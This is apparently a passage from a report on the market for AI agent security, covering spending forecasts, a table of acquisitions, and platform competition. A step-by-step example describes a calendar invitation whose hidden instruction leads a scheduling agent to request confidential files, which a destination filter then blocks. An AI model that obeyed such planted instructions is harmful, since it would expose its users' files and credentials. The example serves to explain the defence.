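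Gartner's forecast may be too high or too low, but buyers could afford the forecast spending. Spending on securing AI is about 1% of information security spending in 2026. Gartner expects it to grow by about $1.9 billion in 2027, which is less than 1% of 2026 security spending, so a company could pay for its share by raising its security budget slightly, without cancelling anything.

Demand seems to exist as well. In a survey for Notable Capital, which invests in security startups including Torq, more than 70% of security chiefs said their companies already had agents in production. More than half described their AI security tools as early-stage or immature. Nearly a quarter expected their security budgets to rise by up to 10% in 2026, but the survey doesn't show how much the companies plan to spend on agent security.

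Gartner expects startups to benefit more in some parts of the market than in others. It thinks established vendors will probably keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, because customers can add these functions to systems they already use. Startups are entering application security and usage control in larger numbers, and those two segments are worth $941 million in 2026, a third of the total.

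## Acquisitions and competition from large platforms

Startups that protect agents are often acquired soon after a large funding round. Zenity agreed to a sale less than four months after raising $125 million, and Oasis was acquired within six months of raising $120 million. The table lists the main purchases of firms that protect AI systems or agents since 2025. Most entries come from Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Software Strategies Blog and PYMNTS. "Bought" means that sources describe the purchase as made but give no closing date.

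| Date | Buyer | Target | Price | Main product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | About $500 million, reported | Security for AI models | Bought |
| 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs | Undisclosed | MCP scanner | Bought |
| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Undisclosed | Protection for models and agents | Bought |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $100 million, reported | Control of AI use | Bought |
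| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Undisclosed | Protection for AI use | Bought |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million, reported | Protection for AI applications | Bought |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million, announced | Filters and simulated attacks | Bought |
| Early 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | $231 million or $400 million, reported | Checks on packages and add-ons | Completed in April |
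| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Undisclosed | Simulated attacks | Announced |
| May 2026 | Cisco | Astrix | About $400 million, reported | Agent identity | Bought |
| June 2026 | SailPoint | Entro Security | Undisclosed | Agent identity | Bought |
| June 2026 | F5 | SurePath AI | $50 million, reported | Discovery of AI use | Bought |
| July or August 2026 | Okta | Permiso Security | Undisclosed | Agent identity | Bought |
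| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Undisclosed | Gateway and AI controls | Bought |
| September 2026 | Cyera | Oasis Security | $1 billion, reported | Agent identity | Completed on 3 September |
| October 2026 | Workday | C1.ai | Undisclosed | Agent identity | Bought |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Undisclosed | Protected processing of sensitive data | Agreed |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | $400 million, reported | Testing and runtime filters | Agreed |
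| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million, reported | Simulated attacks | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Vanta | Pillar Security | Undisclosed | Inventory, testing and control of agents | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Clutch Security | About $500 million, reported | Agent identity | Talks only |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million, announced | Inventory and control of agents | Agreed |

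The known prices add up to about $3.9 billion, excluding Clutch and using the lower price for Koi. That is less than a tenth of the $43.9 billion that CrowdStrike agreed in November to pay for Zscaler, a network security company. Only 13 of the 426 cybersecurity deals that SecurityWeek tracked in 2025 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

Five of the 14 firms sold in 2026 specialise in agent identity, and Clutch would be a sixth. Large companies already pay a supplier to manage their employees' logins, and that supplier can add agents as another type of account. Invariant is the only firm in the table that became known for MCP security.

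Prices reported during talks have been unreliable. In January, Verdict's *Palo Alto Networks in talks to acquire Koi Security for $400m* gave the reported price for Koi as about $400 million. TechCrunch later put it at $231 million, according to UA.News' *Palo Alto Networks in talks to buy Clutch Security for $500 million*. Early reports put Astrix's price at $250 million to $350 million, according to Techzine's *Cisco aims to make AI agents safer with proposed acquisition of Astrix*, and later ones put it at about $400 million.

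The figure for Clutch deserves the same caution. It would be about 50 times the firm's annual recurring revenue, which TechCrunch's source put at nearly $10 million, and almost six times its January 2025 valuation. Clubic's *Clés API, accès secrets* notes that the talks could still fail.

### F5 and Zenity

F5 sells products that receive requests sent to a company's applications and can inspect each one before forwarding or rejecting it. On 3 December 2026, F5 announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million, plus shares to retain Zenity's employees.

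Zenity's software maps a company's agents, the tools and data each can reach, and what each is meant to do. For example, it could flag an agent that can change a database it only needs to read. Administrators describe forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and the software turns the description into rules, according to Deutscher's *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (2026). When an agent breaks a rule, Zenity blocks the action or shuts the agent down.

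F5 could reject a request but had little information about the agent's task, so it saw no problem with a valid request made for the wrong purpose. Zenity had that information but could stop an action only through its connections to other companies' agent platforms, and Otto reported that it could enforce its rules only as far as each platform allowed.

F5's own example is a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to expose files and passwords. If the combined product works as planned, the defence would go roughly like this:

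1. Zenity has already recorded that the agent's job is to arrange meetings.
2. The agent reads the invitation, follows the hidden instruction and requests a confidential file. The request carries valid credentials.
3. F5's product, which stands in front of the file store, compares the request with Zenity's record of the agent's job and rejects it.
4. The agent stays online and goes on arranging the meeting.
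5. F5's traffic records go to Zenity's models, which use them to refine their picture of normal behaviour.

The design is sensible because it puts the block at the destination, where an agent can't easily avoid it. But it still has to judge whether a permitted action is what the user wants, since a user may really want a confidential contract attached to the meeting. The block also works only if F5 sits in front of the system the agent is trying to reach. If both the agent and the files are in another company's cloud, the customer may depend on what that company lets Zenity do. F5 published no test of the combination.

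F5's earlier marketing is another reason for caution. When F5 bought SurePath AI in June, it advertised a platform that would classify agents' activity by intent, so that security teams would know why something was running. Six months later, its chief product officer, Kunal Anand, said that F5 on its own enforces "without agent context".

Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* gave a higher price than F5 did, with $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. Both prices could be right, because F5's figure leaves out the shares for employees and Zenity's own cash, which a buyer normally pays for separately. Zenity still had tens of millions of dollars from its August round, according to Globes' *אקזיט סייבר*, a Hebrew report on the sale.

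Even the lower price is $200 million above Zenity's valuation in August. F5 expects Zenity to add about $20 million in revenue in the fiscal year ending September 2027. F5 would own the company for six to nine months of that year, so the forecast implies yearly revenue of about $27 million to $40 million. F5 is paying roughly 18 to 26 times Zenity's implied yearly revenue, a much lower multiple than the one reported for Clutch.

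F5 plans to borrow up to $500 million to buy Zenity and expects its operating margin to fall by about one percentage point in fiscal 2027. Its shares rose by as much as 18% in after-hours trading, according to *F5 kauft Zenity für rund 700 Mio. Dollar und setzt auf KI-Agenten-Sicherheit*. F5 raised its sales forecast at the same time, so investors weren't necessarily reacting to the acquisition. Globes also linked the rise to hopes that an F5 product could help companies replace encryption that is under threat.

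F5 expects to complete the purchase in its second fiscal quarter, which runs from January to March 2027, if regulators approve.

### Why large firms buy

A large security company can sell a startup's product to customers it already has. Cisco plans to build Astrix's functions into Duo (its login product) and two other products, according to Techzine's *Cisco acquires Astrix Security to secure AI agents*. Duo's customers have already approved Cisco as a supplier and know the software, while Astrix had to win each customer separately. A buyer might pay 20 times revenue or more partly because it expects to sell far more of the product than the startup could.

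Many large acquirers also already have products in a position to stop an agent. F5's products handle requests to its customers' applications, and CrowdStrike's software runs on its customers' computers, while a startup's gateway requires customers to redirect their agents through a new product. CrowdStrike plans to feed Dreadnode's findings into Falcon Guardian, which would use them to recommend fixes, according to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Dreadnode uses more than 100 attack methods and tests the MCP servers an agent relies on.

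F5's purchase of Zenity also includes more than 30 threat researchers, out of 260 employees. F5 gains the publicity from their findings and their role in the OWASP list of agent risks.

Buying a startup is also faster than building a product. Globes' *Tenable acquires Israeli AI cybersecurity co Apex* reports that Tenable paid about $100 million for Apex, a two-year-old firm that had raised only $7 million. Apex was so young that Tenable was probably paying mostly for the team and a head start. Cisco announced purchases of Galileo (which monitors AI systems), Astrix and WideField (which tracks identities and sessions), all within a few months. Kovar's *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap* (2026) quotes an executive at a Cisco partner, who said that Cisco had a gap and was "obviously looking to close it".

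Acquiring a startup can save less time than it seems, because the buyer still has to integrate the products. Vanta, which sells compliance software, expects to integrate Pillar's platform over the course of 2027.

### Products from the platform owners

Startups and the security companies that buy them also compete with the owners of the platforms that agents run on. Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale on 1 May 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. It costs $15 per user per month.

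Google has added support for MCP servers to Security Operations, its product for security teams, and connected it to Model Armor, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. In March its parent company, Alphabet, completed the $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud security firm that also has MCP features. Amazon's cloud division offers one of the seven gateways that GatewayBench tested. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has also added MCP features.

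Unlike an outside firm, a platform owner can add a check at any point in its own software, with full access to the user's request and the agent's pending action. It also decides what information outside security products receive and whether they can block anything. F5 listed Zenity's dependence on such permissions among the weaknesses it gave as reasons for the deal.

### AI developers that buy security firms

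On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications with simulated attacks. OpenAI says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use these tools. OpenAI plans to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for running agents, so that customers can test agents where they build them. It didn't disclose the price.

The purchase gives OpenAI an interest in Promptfoo's results, because a company might use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's. OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Outsiders can therefore inspect the public tests and continue with their own copy if they lose confidence in OpenAI's version.

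Anthropic agreed in October to buy Opaque Systems, whose team will join Anthropic and work on security controls for its models, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Opaque uses protections built into computer hardware to let companies process sensitive data without exposing it. Neither side disclosed the price. In February, Opaque raised $24 million and reported a valuation of about $300 million (OPAQUE, 2026).

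Opaque had moved from protecting data to producing cryptographic evidence of which program ran, where it ran and under which policies. Dumitrescu reported in *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic* that Opaque argued organisations needed to verify independently how agents behaved. Anthropic, its new owner, makes agents that customers would want to verify. This matters less than it would for an ordinary monitoring product, because customers may be able to check cryptographic evidence without trusting its producer, though they would need public tools to do so. Opaque contributed to several open projects, including Confidential MCP, and their future under Anthropic is unclear.

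In May, Anthropic had also bought Stainless, which makes tools that generate MCP servers from a description of a service (Anthropic, 2026). Although Stainless isn't a security company, its tools could make some security products less necessary. For instance, if they added safe handling of web addresses to every server they generated, developers would have fewer chances to introduce the request forgery that Mohiuddin kept finding.

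### Will the platforms absorb the startups?

The case for expecting large platforms to absorb these security tools is that most customers will accept a reasonable control that comes with a platform they already use. They avoid another contract, and the platform owner can usually place its checks closer to the agent. Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance, which supports this view.

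The startups reply that companies use agents from many suppliers and want someone other than the supplier to check those agents. Gartner agrees. Its market guide, quoted in Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition* (2025), advises companies to stay independent of any single model or hosting provider for reasons of scalability, flexibility, cost control and trust. Most of these reasons concern the danger of being tied to one supplier, and they don't show that outside products detect more attacks.

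EchoLeak is better evidence for an outside check, because it got past Microsoft's own filters and Aim found it. But Aim's work helped every Copilot customer, including those that bought nothing from Aim, so the case shows the value of outside research more clearly than the value of an outside product.

How much a company gains from an outside vendor's security product depends on which agents it runs. If nearly all of them run in Microsoft's software, Agent 365 may be enough. A company with agents in Copilot Studio, Agentforce and two code editors would need several suppliers' controls, each with its own rules and logs, and may prefer one product that covers all its agents.

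The startups' reply is a strong argument for independent products but a much weaker one for small companies. F5, Cisco and CrowdStrike don't depend on selling one model or agent platform either, and they can offer the same neutrality with more support staff. The purchases so far fit this pattern. AI developers made two of the 21 completed or agreed deals in the table, and most of the other buyers were security companies.

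Acquirers also don't seem to expect Microsoft to take the whole market. Cyera completed its $1 billion purchase of Oasis four months after Agent 365 went on sale, and F5 agreed to pay $700 million for Zenity three months later. They could be wrong, and some may have acted partly to keep up with competitors. Still, a startup in this market currently looks more likely to be bought by a larger security company than put out of business by a platform's built-in controls.

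### What happens to customers

After an acquisition, a customer that chose a small specialist may end up with a supplier that has different priorities. Software Strategies Blog warns that Protect AI's plans now follow Palo Alto's strategy instead of the needs of its original customers. For a company that uses Okta for logins and bought Astrix's product, the best new features may appear in Cisco's competing login product, Duo.

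Promises made to customers when a startup is acquired may not last. Anaconda said that Enkrypt AI's products, plans and support would stay the same while the two companies worked towards a unified platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*. Anaconda didn't say what would happen to the separate products afterwards. Before signing, a customer can ask for a fixed price for the length of the contract, notice before a product is discontinued and a way to export its rules and logs.

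Selling a startup to a larger company can also help its customers. Software Strategies Blog notes that signing eight large customers early on didn't give Runlayer a support organisation or a compliance programme. A large buyer has both, and is less likely to run out of money.

### What became of mcp-scan

Invariant Labs' free tool mcp-scan remained available after the sale to Snyk but became less open. In January 2026, Ecosyste.ms still listed its code under Invariant's name, with a description offering to "constrain, log and scan" MCP connections. By May the tool was called Snyk Agent Scan. Anyone who installs the old package now gets Snyk's version, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Assess*.

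The new version checks skills as well as servers and supports more than a dozen agents, and developers were still updating it in August. But Snyk lists commands only for scanning and inspecting, so the tool seems to have lost the functions that constrained and logged live connections. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a hands-on test in May, found that the tool could list a machine's servers and skills without an account but needed a Snyk token to search for vulnerabilities. For regular monitoring across a company, the tool reports to Evo, Snyk's commercial platform.

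The code remains under an open-source licence, so anyone may copy and change it, but a copy would be of limited use because part of the analysis runs on Snyk's servers. Snyk also doesn't accept outside contributions to the code, so users have to report problems and wait for Snyk to fix them.

The change affects researchers most. Hasan and colleagues relied on mcp-scan for their 2025 estimate of tool poisoning. Snyk now treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks accounts that do it. Snyk offers a separate service to registries and other projects on request, so a similar study is still possible. However, the researchers would need permission from a company whose product they might be evaluating.

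### What happens to published research

Snyk continued to do security research after buying Invariant. It scanned 3,984 skills and reported that 36.8% had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. Human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, far fewer than the percentages might suggest. The study is useful, but it also advertises the scanner that Snyk released alongside its work on skills.

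An acquisition may affect which flaws a security team publishes. A startup gains attention by embarrassing a large company and has few business relationships to damage. A large security company often has partnerships with the cloud and software companies whose products its researchers examine. No published account of these acquisitions shows a buyer suppressing a finding, but outsiders would rarely learn of it if one did.

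Zenity will be a clearer test than Invariant of whether an acquisition affects how a security team discloses flaws, because its research team is larger and has a record of publishing flaws in widely used agents. F5 says it will combine the team's work with that of its own research group, F5 Labs. Customers could compare how often the team names flaws in major platforms, and how long it waits to publish them, in the year before and the year after the sale.
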